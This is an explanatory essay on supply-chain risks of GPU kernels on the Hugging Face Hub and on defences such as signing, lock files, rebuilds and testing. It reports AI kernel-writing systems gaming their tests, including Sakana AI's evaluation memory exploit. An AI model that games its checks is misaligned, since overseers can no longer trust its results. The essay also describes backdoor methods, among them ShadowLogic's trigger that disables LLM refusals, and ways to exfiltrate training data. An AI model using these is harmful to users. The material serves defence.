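In the second main experiment, AiSPY read five settings during training, including the learning rate and the batch size, and hid them in the model for an accomplice to recover. Companies that publish a model often keep its training settings secret because finding good ones can take weeks of computing. The researchers allowed 7,104 possible combinations, so the hidden message fit in 14 bits.

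The tests covered 19 combinations of language model and dataset, using five models from DistilGPT-2 (82 million weights) to Llama 2 (7 billion). One method encoded each bit of the message in very slight changes to 1,024 weights. The accomplice recovered the message without error in all 57 runs, and the message survived further training and the removal of half the weights. The other method was for models that the accomplice could only question. AiSPY trained the model to answer certain odd questions with code words, such as "willow" for a learning rate of 0.00001, and the accomplice could recover the whole message with nine questions.

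The value of the stolen settings is less certain. On one dataset, Llama 2 reached a perplexity of 11.0 with the best settings and 385.4 with what the researchers call default settings. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. But the "default" settings were picked at random from the list of candidates, and they left the model far worse than before fine-tuning, when its perplexity was 24.6. A competent rival would have noticed and tried other settings. On another dataset, the difference was much smaller, with perplexities of 8.0 and 11.4.

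### What carries over to a kernel from the Hub

A program normally passes a Hub kernel only the inputs of the operator it implements, so in this respect the kernel resembles a TensorRT extension more than an ONNX Runtime extension. A ReLU kernel, for example, does not receive the training labels or the learning rate because it does not need them, though its device code could search GPU memory for some of this data.

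Malicious host code could attach hooks that give it access to gradients in other layers, so a kernel package containing such code could probably do much of what AiSPY did during training. This would be much harder for a package in which only the device code was malicious.

Two smaller experiments with AiSPY came closer to a Hub kernel. In the first, Rahaman and colleagues built a TensorRT extension as a compiled library containing a CUDA kernel. It worked on the last step of an image classifier, where the model has produced a score for each of ten classes. A separate detector looked for a visible patch in the image. If s is the list of scores, the extension did the following:

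```
f(s) = s        no patch: return the scores unchanged
g(s) = s + b    patch found: raise the score of the attacker's class
```

The classifier chose the attacker's class for 94.3% of images with the patch, although its weights were unchanged. This is the clearest evidence that a CUDA kernel can contain such a backdoor. However, the extension's detector could examine the whole image, and its kernel could change the final scores directly. These are big advantages over a kernel in the middle of a language model, which receives only lists of numbers and whose changes pass through many more layers.

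In one test on CIFAR-10, a small version of T found 98.3% of the triggers but also reacted to 1.75% of ordinary images, or about one in 57. That is often enough for a user to notice that something was wrong, so an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would need a more distinctive trigger.

In the second experiment, the researchers disguised an extension as a normalisation step in a BERT-type language model. It returned exactly the right numbers, so comparing results could not have exposed it. On each call it also copied the layer's data, 98,304 numbers or 384 kilobytes, to the computer's main memory. At 100 requests a second, it would copy about 39 megabytes a second. A normalisation kernel from the Hub receives similar data and could copy it the same way, but the copying needs host code, and another program would still have to send the data off the machine.

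As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a backdoor of this kind in a CUDA kernel distributed through the Hub or a similar site. Researchers have shown delivery through a repository and a malicious kernel separately. Pluto Security made Transformers load code from a kernel repository, but that code was Python running on the CPU. The AiSPY extension contained a malicious CUDA kernel, but its developers tested it only on their own machines.

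### Backdoors in the graph, the compiler and the random numbers

Researchers have put backdoors in several other components that people rarely check. Some of these attacks help show what a malicious kernel could do and which parts of an attack would be difficult.

In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) altered a model's computation graph, the list of operations that an ONNX file stores alongside the weights. They added a few operations that checked for a trigger phrase and, if it was present, stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. The weights did not change, so a hash would reveal the alteration only if it also covered the graph.

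To find out what to change, the researchers ran 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts through the model and recorded its internal activations. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gave them a direction linked to refusing. When the trigger was present, the altered graph used this direction to adjust the outputs of the normalisation steps throughout the model. The share of harmful requests that succeeded on a standard test set rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 mini and from 0% to 70% for Llama 3.2 3B. The models took about 1.2% longer to respond.

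A malicious normalisation kernel could make much the same adjustment, since it produces the numbers that Schulz and colleagues changed. The trigger would be harder to implement. The altered graph found the phrase by comparing token IDs, and it left a marker in the model's stored keys to keep the backdoor active for the rest of the answer. A normalisation kernel does not normally receive the token IDs or those keys.

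An older attack, *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), put the malicious code in TVM, a compiler that many companies use for whole AI models. The compiler added a backdoor that worked every time the trigger was present and had no effect on other inputs. Checking the training data, the weights or the model's design could not reveal the backdoor, because the compiler added it after these were finished.

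ImpNet's trigger is a pattern of repetition. In text, for example, the word "and" has to recur at certain intervals, with no others in between. A reader would notice nothing odd. The ImpNet paper estimates the difficulty of guessing the text trigger at 22 bits, or about one chance in 4 million, and reports finding no instance of the pattern in Wikipedia. For images, the figure is 300 bits, which makes guessing infeasible.

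This kind of trigger depends on which tokens are the same, not on what they are. A kernel in the first layer could often detect this, since in many models identical tokens arrive there as identical lists of numbers. The difficulty of recognising meaning therefore gives less protection against an attacker who can write the prompt than against one who wants the backdoor to react to other people's ordinary questions, because only the second needs a trigger that means something.

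In *DiffusionHijack*, published in May 2026, You, Zheng and colleagues tampered with an image model's random-number generator. Models such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture that fits the prompt. With the same weights, settings, prompt and noise, they normally produce the same picture. The attack replaced the function that supplies the noise with one that always returned noise the attacker had chosen.

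On three versions of Stable Diffusion, pictures made under the attack scored 1.00 for similarity, where 1 means identical, in all 100 trials for each setting. Pictures made with normal noise scored about 0.18 to 0.40. The perfect score is less surprising given that many users deliberately fix the noise to make the same picture again, and they get the same score. To produce a particular picture, the attacker also has to know the prompt in advance.

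When the attacker did not know the prompt, the similarity at the usual settings was only 0.22. Two ordinary pictures made from the same prompt scored 0.18 on the same model, so the attacker had some influence on the picture but was far from controlling it. The tampering was in host software, but PyTorch also uses kernels to generate random numbers on a GPU, and a malicious kernel could presumably tamper with them in the same way.

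### Weights that misbehave only on some hardware

Two other attacks from 2026 put the backdoor in the weight file and don't need a malicious kernel. Whether the backdoor activates can still depend on which kernel is used.

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In an example from *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026), a program squares 0.01 and adds up 10,000 copies of the result. The exact answer is 1. An NVIDIA A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905, because the software selected a different kernel for each card and the two kernels grouped the additions differently.

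Rounding differences between GPUs are normally harmless. Researchers exploited them by changing an image classifier's weights until one chosen image lay almost exactly on the border between two classes. They then made further tiny changes until the rounding put the image in one class on one GPU and in the other class on another. Someone investigating a wrong answer might therefore see the right one if they used a different GPU from the one in production.

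Möller and colleagues tried this with three classifiers on five GPU set-ups, using 100 images for each pair of set-ups. It succeeded at least 94% of the time for almost every pair, and the altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance. The exception was a whole A100 paired with part of an A100, where one classifier gave bit-for-bit identical results on both. The attack works only for images chosen beforehand. It succeeded more than half the time with up to four images in the same model, but became ineffective with more.

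Other researchers developed an attack that works without being restricted to chosen inputs. It uses inference optimisation, techniques that make a finished model run faster. Their altered language models behaved normally until someone turned the optimisation on, which activated the backdoor. Across seven openly available models, four tasks and three optimisation tools, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time. The researchers also designed three defences, which reduced its success rate to 2% or less.

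A hash is little help against either attack if the model's publisher also planted the backdoor, because the published hash will match the malicious file. Testing the kernels wouldn't help either, because they work correctly. Kernels from the Hub can also change a model's rounding, so a backdoored model could pass every test with PyTorch's own kernels and start to misbehave when the user sets `use_kernels=True`. Nobody seems to have tried this with kernels from the Hub.

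## Checking who published a kernel and whether the binary matches its source

Most people who download a compiled kernel never look at its machine code. They rely on knowing who published it and on nobody having changed it since. To help users check this, Hugging Face approves publishers, lets authors sign their builds, and lets users pin a kernel to one exact build. It is also trying to make builds reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the same source gets identical files.

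### Who may publish, and whose kernels load by default

Account owners request permission to publish kernels by using "Request Kernels Creation" in their settings, according to Hugging Face's *Migrating from older versions*. This permission does not make an account a trusted publisher, so loading its kernels still requires `trust_remote_code=True`. Hugging Face gives `Atlas-Inference/gdn` as an example.

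Hugging Face describes a trusted publisher as an organisation that the community trusts "to act in good faith". The Hub shows a badge on these publishers' kernels, and programs can check the same status through the `trustedKernelPublisher` flag. Hugging Face does not appear to have published its criteria for granting the status, or to have said whether anyone reads an organisation's code before granting it. For attention kernels in Transformers, Hugging Face trusts only `kernels-community` because it "cannot verify every repo", though it may add other repositories later.

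The badge describes the organisation, not the individual kernel. Hugging Face's page for *aiter-kernels*, a kernel in the `kernels-community` collection, already had the badge when the repository was one day old. An automated account, `kernels-bot`, had uploaded the build files about 15 hours earlier. Users could not tell from the badge whether anyone outside the project had run the kernel.

It is also unclear how a publisher loses the status. This matters if an organisation changes hands, or if it deletes its account and someone else registers the name. If the `kernels` library checks the publisher's status on the Hub every time it loads a kernel, Hugging Face could stop new loads within minutes. If the list of trusted publishers is included in the library, old versions would continue to treat the organisation as trusted until users upgraded. In either case, Hugging Face could not remove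 the kernel from programs that were already running it.

### Pinning a kernel to one exact build

A program that asks for `version=1` can still load malicious changes, because an attacker can upload them to the branch it loads from, `v1`. Uploads go to that branch unless the author chooses another, according to Hugging Face's *CLI reference for kernel-builder*. Since version 0.15, the library has refused to load a kernel from the Hub unless the program names a version or revision.

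Even an honest update can reach users before its automated test runs. Hugging Face's *Building and testing kernels with GitHub Actions* recommends one automated workflow that compiles the kernel and uploads it to the Hub, and another that downloads it from there and tests it on a GPU. An author who follows the example therefore publishes the new build to everyone using that version before the test starts.

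A lock file avoids both problems. Hugging Face's *kernels lock* describes how to make one:

1. The programmer lists each kernel and its version in the project's settings file, `pyproject.toml`.
2. The command `kernels lock .` finds the current commit of each kernel and writes it to a file called `kernels.lock`, with a hash for every build.
3. The programmer saves both files with the project, so that colleagues and servers use the same commit.
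4. The command `kernels download .` fetches the locked kernels.

A shortened entry looks like this:

```
"repo_id": "kernels-community/activation",
"sha": "ece277f9...",
"variants": {
  "torch210-cu128-x86_64-windows": { "hash": "sha256-cbf085e1..." },
  "torch29-metal-aarch64-darwin":  { "hash": "sha256-9f665b54..." }
}
```

The value after `sha` identifies a saved state of the Hub repository that holds the compiled files. The source code's commit is separate and appears in the kernel's identifier, such as `30dc0ae` in `_relu_cuda_30dc0ae`.

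A project with a lock file keeps using the build it recorded, even if an attacker later uploads a malicious one under the publisher's name. Programs that ask for `version=1` can receive the malicious build the next time they download the kernel. But if a programmer creates the lock file after the malicious upload and before the publisher repairs the branch, the project will keep using the malicious build even after the repair. In the LiteLLM attack, pins to older versions would have protected the many users whose installs fetched the newest version automatically.

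Locking takes some care. According to Hugging Face's *Locking kernel/layer versions*, it works for projects that use setuptools, a common Python packaging tool, and the library can find the lock file only after the user has installed the project. The program must then call `get_locked_kernel` instead of `get_kernel`, and use `LockedLayerRepository` for replacement layers. A programmer who locks one kernel could easily forget another that Transformers or another library loads on its own.

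`get_locked_kernel` downloads the kernel if it is missing from the machine. `load_kernel` raises an error instead, which suits a production server that should not be fetching code. Pinning also stops security fixes from arriving automatically, so someone has to renew the lock file from time to time and decide whether to trust the new builds.

### Signing a build without a long-lived key

A lock file can show that a kernel has not changed since it was locked, but not that it came from its supposed author. Signing is meant to provide that evidence.

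In a traditional scheme, the author keeps a private key and signs every release with it. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The weakness is that the private key may sit on a laptop for years, and a thief who copies it can sign anything. Hugging Face instead uses Sigstore, a free signing service that replaces the permanent key with one that is useful only for a short time. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process for AI models. For a kernel it works roughly as follows:

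1. An automated workflow on GitHub builds the kernel. The build's `metadata.json` contains a digest, which is a hash that covers the other files.
2. The workflow gets a token from GitHub that identifies the workflow and its source repository.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that links this identity to a new public key. The certificate soon expires.
4. The workflow signs `metadata.json` with the matching private key and stores the signature beside it as `metadata.json.sigstore`.
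5. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log.

The log lets a publisher watch for signatures it did not expect. Someone inside a company who secretly signed a malicious release in the company's name would leave a public record of the signature.

A user can check a kernel by running `kernels verify-signature`. According to Hugging Face's *kernels verify-signature*, the command checks that Hugging Face's tool accepts the signer's identity, that the signature matches `metadata.json`, and that the other files match the digest in that file.

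Someone who stole the publisher's Hub password would find it hard to pass all these checks. If they replaced the `.so` file, it would no longer match the digest in `metadata.json`. If they updated the digest, `metadata.json` would no longer match its signature. They could sign the new `metadata.json` using their own GitHub workflow, but the signature, though valid, would come from an identity that the tool does not accept.

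However, an approved identity belongs to a workflow, so anyone who can change what the workflow does can get its signature on a malicious kernel without stealing a key. Hugging Face's example workflow for building kernels is fairly exposed to this because it uses a build component from that component's `main` branch and fetches `kernel-builder` without specifying a version. An attacker who altered either one could run code in an author's next build. LiteLLM lost its publishing credentials in a similar way, through a security scanner that was not pinned to a specific version.

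The example also stores a Hugging Face access token in the author's GitHub settings and passes it to the computer that does the build. That computer logs every command by default, so the script must turn this off before using the token. Authors may soon not need such tokens. Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) announced that, since 8 June 2026, GitHub workflows can log in to the Hub directly and publish without a stored secret. Hugging Face calls this "Trusted Publishing", the term PyPI uses for the same technique. This login method is unrelated to the trusted publisher badge.

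### Gaps in the signature check

In July 2026, `get_kernel` loaded kernels without checking their signatures, because Hugging Face wanted to test the system further. It is unclear whether later versions of the library, such as 0.18.3 from November, check them automatically. To be certain, users can run the command themselves before loading a kernel.

There also appears to be no public count of signed kernels. In Hugging Face's sample output, the ReLU kernel from `kernels-community` has a valid signature, but the FlashAttention-2 kernel from the same publisher has none. These were the two most downloaded kernels on the September list. Hugging Face says unsigned builds usually predate the signing system, and it may have signed the FlashAttention-2 kernel since it wrote the example.

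As long as many legitimate kernels are unsigned, an attacker can delete a kernel's signature without drawing much attention. The command would report "signature not found", as it does for an old build, and many users would ignore the message. The `--filter-unsigned` option skips unsigned builds, so someone who used it to shorten the output might not notice that a signature had disappeared. Refusing to load unsigned kernels would stop this attack, but it would also block every legitimate kernel whose author had not yet signed it.

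By default, the command checks only the build that fits the user's computer. In one of Hugging Face's examples, a kernel has 19 builds for different combinations of PyTorch, CUDA and processor, and the command would check only one. Someone who tests a kernel on a workstation and then runs it on a server with different software should add `--all-variants`.

The publisher's branch could also move to a different commit between the signature check and the later call to `get_kernel`, because the user gives the check command a version number, not a commit. One of the flaws in Diffusers arose from this kind of gap between checking code and loading it. A user could run `kernels lock` before and after the signature check and compare the two commits. If they match, the check almost certainly covered the build in the lock file.

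A signature does not prove that a build is recent. Someone who stole a publisher's Hub token could re-upload an older build that has a known memory error, along with its genuine signature.

Red Hat's protection for Triton kernels, by contrast, checks them as they load, so nobody has to remember to run a separate command. Red Hat has contributed the file-handling module this needs to the wider project and published it on PyPI. However, Red Hat's task is simpler than the Hub's, because an operator who generates the kernels can also sign them and refuse all others. The Hub has to handle many publishers and builds that predate signing.

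### Signatures on PyPI, npm and NVIDIA's catalogue

PyPI has more experience with this kind of signing, having offered attestations to all projects since November 2024 (Nesbitt 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*). An attestation is a signed statement about a file, and PyPI's usual kind records which workflow or other approved publisher uploaded it. On npm, the main site for JavaScript packages, an attestation can also name the source repository, the commit and the build workflow, so a reviewer knows which source to read.

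Requiring a valid attestation would have blocked only the later malicious releases in the 2024 attack on Ultralytics. The first malicious releases had valid attestations because they came from the project's own compromised workflow. The attackers uploaded the later ones with a leaked access token, and those had no attestations. This difference still helped investigators work out how each release had been published.

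A site that approves a source repository by name can also end up trusting the wrong person, because the name can pass to a new owner, as the account names of deleted Hugging Face users can. Nesbitt describes a report showing that npm had tied its approvals to a repository's name instead of its permanent ID. Since October 2026, npm has cancelled such approvals if nobody validates them within 48 hours. Hugging Face checks that a kernel's signature comes from a trusted GitHub repository, but it has not explained whether it identifies that repository by name or by ID.

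Hugging Face's `kernels` library, which loads kernels, has a PyPI attestation. On 12 November 2026, PyPI verified that version 0.18.3 came from its stated publisher. The release includes 29 prebuilt packages for different systems, so even users who never load a third-party kernel are trusting files that Hugging Face built.

NVIDIA signs models in its NGC catalogue, where it distributes its AI software. A badge marks the signed models, and users can check them with open-source tools from the Model Signing project of OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security. People who use the catalogue have usually already decided to trust NVIDIA, so they only need to confirm that the file came from there. A valid signature on a model wouldn't protect its user from a malicious kernel, because the kernel is a separate download.

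Linux distributions go further than any of these. Debian and Fedora compile packages on their own machines, from source uploaded by approved contributors, and sign the result. A contributor therefore cannot publish a binary that differs from the source without breaking into the build machines. The Hub, like PyPI, accepts files that the author has already compiled. Hugging Face rents out computers on which authors can build kernels, so it could in principle do every build itself, as Debian does. That would be expensive, because each kernel needs many builds, and it would make Hugging Face's build machines a very attractive target for attackers.

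### Rebuilding a kernel from source

Users don't have to rely on the author's computer if they can repeat the build and get the same file. Ordinary builds rarely allow this, because a compiler may pick up a library that happens to be on the author's machine or store the time of the build in the output.

Hugging Face's build tool, `kernel-builder`, uses Nix, which builds software from a complete list of what the build needs, including the exact compiler, CUDA version and every library. Nix runs the build in a sandbox that hides everything else on the computer. Two people who start from the same list should therefore use the same tools and steps, even on very different machines.

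Matching a binary to its source depends on the kernel's author cooperating. Hugging Face's *Secure your kernels* tells authors never to turn off the build sandbox, though Mac builds don't run in one. Authors should also commit all their changes to Git before building, because otherwise the commit in the kernel's name won't contain all the code that went into the binary. Hugging Face's specification includes an example file called `_relu_e87e0ca_dirty.abi3.so`. "Dirty" is Git's usual term for uncommitted changes, so a user who found it in a published kernel could not be sure that any public commit matched the binary.

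To check the ReLU kernel, a reviewer would do the following:

1. Take the commit, such as `30dc0ae`, from the kernel's name and find it in the author's public source repository.
2. Read the source at that commit.
3. Build the version for the right combination of PyTorch, CUDA and processor with `kernel-builder`.
4. Compare the result with the file on the Hub, for example by hashing both.

The source may be hard to find. The `aiter-kernels` repository on the Hub, for example, held only a folder of builds and a small settings file. The seven-character commit identifier is enough to find the commit but not to identify it securely. It allows about 268 million combinations, so an attacker with an ordinary computer could generate commits until one matched. The reviewer should record the full identifier of the commit they read.

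Building a kernel can also be slow. Hugging Face's example allows six hours to compile all the builds of one kernel, although a reviewer who needs only one build can compile just that one.

The main obstacle is that a recompiled kernel may not match the published binary even if everyone is honest. In June 2026, Hugging Face called full reproducibility "a goal we are working toward". In July it wrote more confidently that users should be able to recompile a kernel and verify it against the public source. The two statements are compatible if the July one describes the goal, and Hugging Face does not appear to have announced reaching it since then. In its documentation, Hugging Face makes the narrower promise that the build tool enforces a reproducible environment and reproducible build steps. The same tools and steps usually produce the same program, but a compiler that divides its work among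 several processors may arrange the output differently each time.

An exact match is strong evidence that the published file came from that source. A mismatch is much harder to interpret, because the reviewer has to read the machine code to work out whether the difference is a harmless change of order or a few added instructions.

### Pull requests with binaries

Hugging Face lets users submit pull requests to other people's repositories on the Hub, so the attack with altered binaries is realistic for kernels. It advises authors never to merge a pull request that contains a `build/` folder, even if the source code looks fine. Authors should instead ask the contributor to resubmit the change without compiled files, then review every changed line, accept the source and build it themselves. They should do this even if they know the contributor well, because someone may have stolen that person's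 account.

Hugging Face also recommends building kernels on a separate computer used for nothing else. The author should log in to it with a key stored on a hardware device that needs a physical touch or similar action, so that malware on their everyday laptop can't quietly start a build.

These rules add very little work for an honest contributor, since the author was going to rebuild the kernel anyway. But they are only instructions, and Hugging Face describes no mechanism that would stop an author from merging a stranger's binaries. `kernel-builder` also has an `upload` command that publishes files already on the author's disk. A user can't tell from a kernel's page whether its author followed the rules. The user could find out by reproducing the binary exactly from source, or perhaps by checking for a valid signature, if the approved workflow itself compiled the kernel.

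### What a matching rebuild takes on trust

A reviewer who rebuilds a kernel with the same tools as its author also reproduces any problem in those tools. If an attacker altered the CUDA compiler to add a backdoor to every attention kernel, the author's and reviewer's copies of the compiler would produce the same malicious file, and the hashes would match. The ImpNet attack planted a backdoor through an AI compiler in this way.

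A reviewer who suspects an open-source compiler can read its code or compile it with a different compiler. NVIDIA's compiler is closed, so reviewers mostly have to trust NVIDIA for the whole chain from source to SASS. There is no sign that anyone has tampered with the compiler, and an attacker able to do so would probably have better uses for the access than a kernel on the Hub. A match between source and binary also doesn't cover machine code that the driver compiles from the PTX on newer GPUs.

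A more practical weakness is that `kernel-builder` downloads prebuilt components from a cache that Hugging Face maintains, because compiling PyTorch and its tools from scratch would take far too long. An intruder who altered that cache could affect both the author and the reviewer. Nix also normally uses a cached result instead of compiling one. If the cache already contained the kernel under review, the reviewer might download the author's file, compare it with itself and conclude that the build was reproducible. To avoid this, the reviewer has to make Nix compile at least the kernel locally.

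### Which attacks each control can stop

The table covers the case where the user checks the signature and an honest rebuild gives an exact match, but neither happens by default today.

| Attack | Publisher approval | Lock file | Signature | Rebuild from source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor account | Helps: Hugging Face can refuse the request, and the kernel doesn't load by default | No: it would pin the impostor's kernel | Helps: the impostor has no approved identity | No: the impostor can publish matching source |
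| Stolen Hub credentials | No: the account is already trusted | Yes, if the user locked a clean build earlier | Yes: the thief can't sign as the approved workflow | Yes: the new file doesn't match the source |
| Compromised workflow | No: the release comes from the real publisher | Yes, if the user locked a clean build earlier | No: the workflow signs the malicious file | Usually: the file doesn't match, unless the reviewer uses the same altered tools |
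| Altered binary in a pull request | No: a trusted publisher accepted it | Yes, if the user locked a clean build earlier | Helps: the stranger's file has no approved signature, unless the author signs it | Yes: the file doesn't match the source |
| Malicious author | Only if Hugging Face refuses or removes them | Only by keeping an older, clean build | No: the author's signature is genuine | Only if the harmful code is missing from the public source |

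The controls work better together. A lock file helps against three of these attacks, but only if the build it recorded was clean, which a signature check or rebuild gives some reason to believe. Approval keeps out most newcomers, who were behind the fake Privacy Filter and Qwen2 models, but it doesn't protect against a stolen account, while signing does. For a project that can add only two controls to Hugging Face's approval, the best choice is probably a signature check followed by a lock file, since both take minutes. Rebuilding takes hours and may end in an ambiguous mismatch, but it is the only one of the four controls that could catch a compromised workflow on the first day.

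### A genuine kernel can still be malicious

Approval, signing and locking are ways to check who published a kernel and whether anyone has changed it, while a rebuild tests whether the binary matches a particular source. A patient attacker could pass all these checks by publishing ten useful kernels, earning trusted status and then adding a backdoor to the source code of the eleventh. The approved workflow would compile and sign that kernel, the lock file would preserve it, and everyone who rebuilt it would get an identical copy. AiSPY's malicious normalisation step, which returned correct results while copying a layer's data, could have passed the same checks.

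Requiring publishers to sign their kernels should deter a company or university group with a reputation to lose. The public log would link a malicious build to a GitHub repository they controlled, and Hugging Face could remove all their kernels at once. Signing is less likely to deter someone who created a GitHub account for the attack, because a certificate identifies an account and a workflow, and neither has to be traceable to a person.

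Reproducible builds offer a better, though indirect, answer. A source review doesn't otherwise protect people who download the binary, because the two may differ. If the build is reproducible, one competent person can read the code, rebuild it and publish the result, and thousands of users can rely on that work by comparing a hash. A malicious author then has to hide the backdoor in source code that strangers may read, where a network connection in a ReLU kernel would stand out.

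But a reviewer could miss the harm. A deliberate memory error looks like an accidental one, and in a long attention kernel, a condition that is true for one input in a billion may look like code for handling a rare case. Most kernels will also never get such a review, since reading optimised CUDA code is slow, specialised work and nobody is obliged to do it. Users of those kernels still depend on the author's honesty, even with a valid signature and an exact rebuild.

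## Testing and analysing a kernel before use

A kernel may be harmful even if a rebuild matches the published source. To check, a user can scan the package, read it, run it on test data, or try to prove that it behaves correctly. Each method covers only part of the package. Running the kernel also runs the publisher's host code, so this requires an isolated machine.

### What the Hub's scanners look for

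*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face scans every uploaded file with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. Hugging Face also searches pickle files for suspicious modules, looks for leaked passwords and keys, and uses scanning services from Protect AI and JFrog. The report predates the Hub's separate kernel repositories, and it is unclear whether all these scans cover them.

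ClamAV can scan a compiled library, but it mainly looks for known malware. It would probably catch a well-known cryptocurrency miner inside a `.so` file, but would be unlikely to catch a few new lines of C++ that read a password file. The pickle scanner doesn't help, because a kernel package doesn't need pickle files.

None of the scans that Digregorio and colleagues list analyses what PTX or SASS code does. An antivirus program could in principle search device code for a known malicious pattern, but someone would first have to find a malicious GPU kernel and publish its pattern. A clean scan is therefore almost no evidence that device code is safe. Scanners can miss even malicious Python. The fake Qwen2 models got past the Hub's scanners, and AiSPY evaded the malware scanners its developers tried.

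Users may still find a clean scan reassuring. A survey by Digregorio and colleagues found that security-oriented names and claims in documentation strongly influenced how safe people felt when loading models. The same researchers found six new flaws in features promoted as secure.

### Reading the source and the machine code

The Python wrapper is the best place to start a review because it is usually short. Code that opens network connections, starts other programs or reads files outside the kernel's own folder is suspicious, since a kernel has little reason to do any of these. A long string of meaningless characters is also suspicious. NVIDIA's *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a set of 235 test problems for AI systems that write kernels, describes submissions that stored machine code as text and loaded it at run time, which bypassed review of the source.

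The C++ and CUDA source takes much longer to review, and small mistakes are easy to miss. Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues (2026), in *KernelArmor*, found this line in an AI-written kernel that shrinks images:

```
const float* xc = x + ((int64_t)(b * C + c)) * H * W;
```

The `int64_t` is meant to make the program calculate a memory position with 64-bit numbers, but the program first works out `b * C + c` with 32-bit numbers. If `b` is 65,536 and `C` is 32,768, their product is one more than the largest number that fits, and the kernel may read from the wrong place. Moving the `int64_t` inside the bracket would fix this.

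If the source isn't available, a reviewer can examine the compiled host library with ordinary reverse-engineering tools. A quick first step is to list the external functions it imports. Network functions in a ReLU library would be very suspicious. Their absence proves little, though, because machine code can call the operating system directly.

Reviewers can check device code by reading its PTX, which *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) calls the lowest documented level of NVIDIA's software. The paper's examples range from 73 lines of PTX for a kernel that adds up numbers to 2,088 for one version of attention. But the GPU normally runs the SASS, and a malicious author could publish harmless PTX beside SASS that does something else. AI agents should make SASS easier to read, as Stapleton's work on the GB10 suggests, but there seems to be no public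 test of how well they find backdoors planted in it.

### Comparing results with a reference

The most common test gives the same random inputs to the new kernel and to a trusted version, such as PyTorch's, and compares the results. These rarely match exactly because of rounding, so the test has to allow small differences. KernelBench, a widely used set of problems for AI-written kernels, accepts a result y if it is close enough to the reference value r:

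```
|y - r| <= 0.01 + 0.01 × |r|
```

If the reference value is 2, anything from 1.97 to 2.03 passes.

This tolerance is far too loose for very small numbers. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of softmax, which turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1. One KernelBench problem has 393,216 scores, so the average share is about 0.0000025. The test allows an error about 4,000 times as large, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes.

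An attacker could exploit the same weakness. Language models use softmax to decide how much attention to give each token. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average share is 0.00001. A malicious kernel could raise one token's share to 0.009, or 900 times the average, and still pass the test.

Tests can also miss faults because of the inputs they use. KernelBench's random inputs lie between 0 and 1, but ReLU changes only negative numbers. A "ReLU" kernel that copied its input unchanged would therefore pass no matter how many times the test ran.

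To measure how much the test misses, Du and colleagues planted thousands of faults in working CUDA code for 188 KernelBench problems. They counted only the 7,384 faults that at least one valid input could reveal. KernelBench's test uses five random inputs per problem, and it missed 16.9% of these faults. The rate depended heavily on the type of fault:

| Type of fault | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
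| Arithmetic | A minus sign instead of a plus | 8.7% |
| Boundary | No check for extra threads | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | Threads no longer wait for one another | 27.8% |
| Precision | 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones | 78.6% |

The mistake in the boundary example is the same as leaving `if (i < n)` out of the ReLU kernel. KernelBench often misses such faults because its arrays tend to divide evenly into blocks, so no threads are left over to run past the end of the array.

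Better inputs catch many more faults. With two well-chosen inputs per problem, Du and colleagues detected 98.0% of the faults, and 94.8% of faults they hadn't used to choose the inputs. But if testers make the inputs too extreme, rounding differences cause correct kernels to fail.

Fuzzing tests a program with many varied and unusual inputs. Sarkar (2026) used it on 24 small kernels in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* and correctly identified all 9 faulty ones and all 15 sound ones. Du and colleagues reconstructed the method from Sarkar's paper and tried it on more than 8,000 faults. It found 86.2% of them and wrongly rejected correct kernels 107 times. Sarkar's own version may do better, but 24 kernels were too few to show how reliable the method is.

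Many users will test a kernel more casually, by running a whole model and checking whether the answers look sensible, but later layers can hide an error made in an earlier one. When Du and colleagues planted faults in complete image-recognition models, KernelBench's inputs missed 11% of the faults in ResNet-18 and 90% in VGG-19. These figures are upper limits because some of the faults may not affect the answer for any input.

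### Random tests and a hidden trigger

An accidental fault usually affects many inputs, because nobody has tried to hide it. If it affects one input in 100, about 300 random tests give a 95% chance of finding it. Random tests can easily miss a malicious trigger, because an attacker can make it as rare as they like.

Suppose a random input matches the trigger with probability p = 2^-32, or about one in 4.3 billion. The chance of finding it at least once in n independent tests is:

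```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

A million random tests have about a 0.023% chance of hitting a 32-bit trigger. A 95% chance requires about 13 billion tests, which would take five months at 1,000 tests a second. With a 64-bit trigger, reaching the same chance at that rate would take about 1.7 billion years.

These figures assume that each test gives only one chance to match the trigger. A simple kernel such as ReLU can process a million numbers in a single test. If the trigger were one particular 32-bit number, a tester could try all 4.3 billion possible values, which a modern GPU could do in seconds. But a malicious ReLU kernel can read the whole array, so its author could require two particular numbers side by side, which is already a 64-bit trigger.

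The attacker can also read the tests, since most are public. If all the test inputs lie between 0 and 1, a trigger containing a negative number will never appear. Only about 13 million suitable random tests would be needed to find ImpNet's 22-bit text trigger with 95% probability, but the tester would have to generate text with the right kind of repetition. Passing a random test is therefore good evidence that a kernel is free of common mistakes, but it does very little to rule out a deliberate backdoor.

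### AI-written kernels that exploit their tests

AI systems that write kernels have often found ways to pass a test without doing the required computation. As far as anyone knows, nobody told them to cheat. Developers rewarded them for fast kernels that passed, and exploiting the test was sometimes the easiest way to get the reward.

The best-known early case came in February 2025, when the Japanese company Sakana AI announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times from its AI CUDA Engineer. A Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found cheating (Import AI, 2025). Sakana AI then admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

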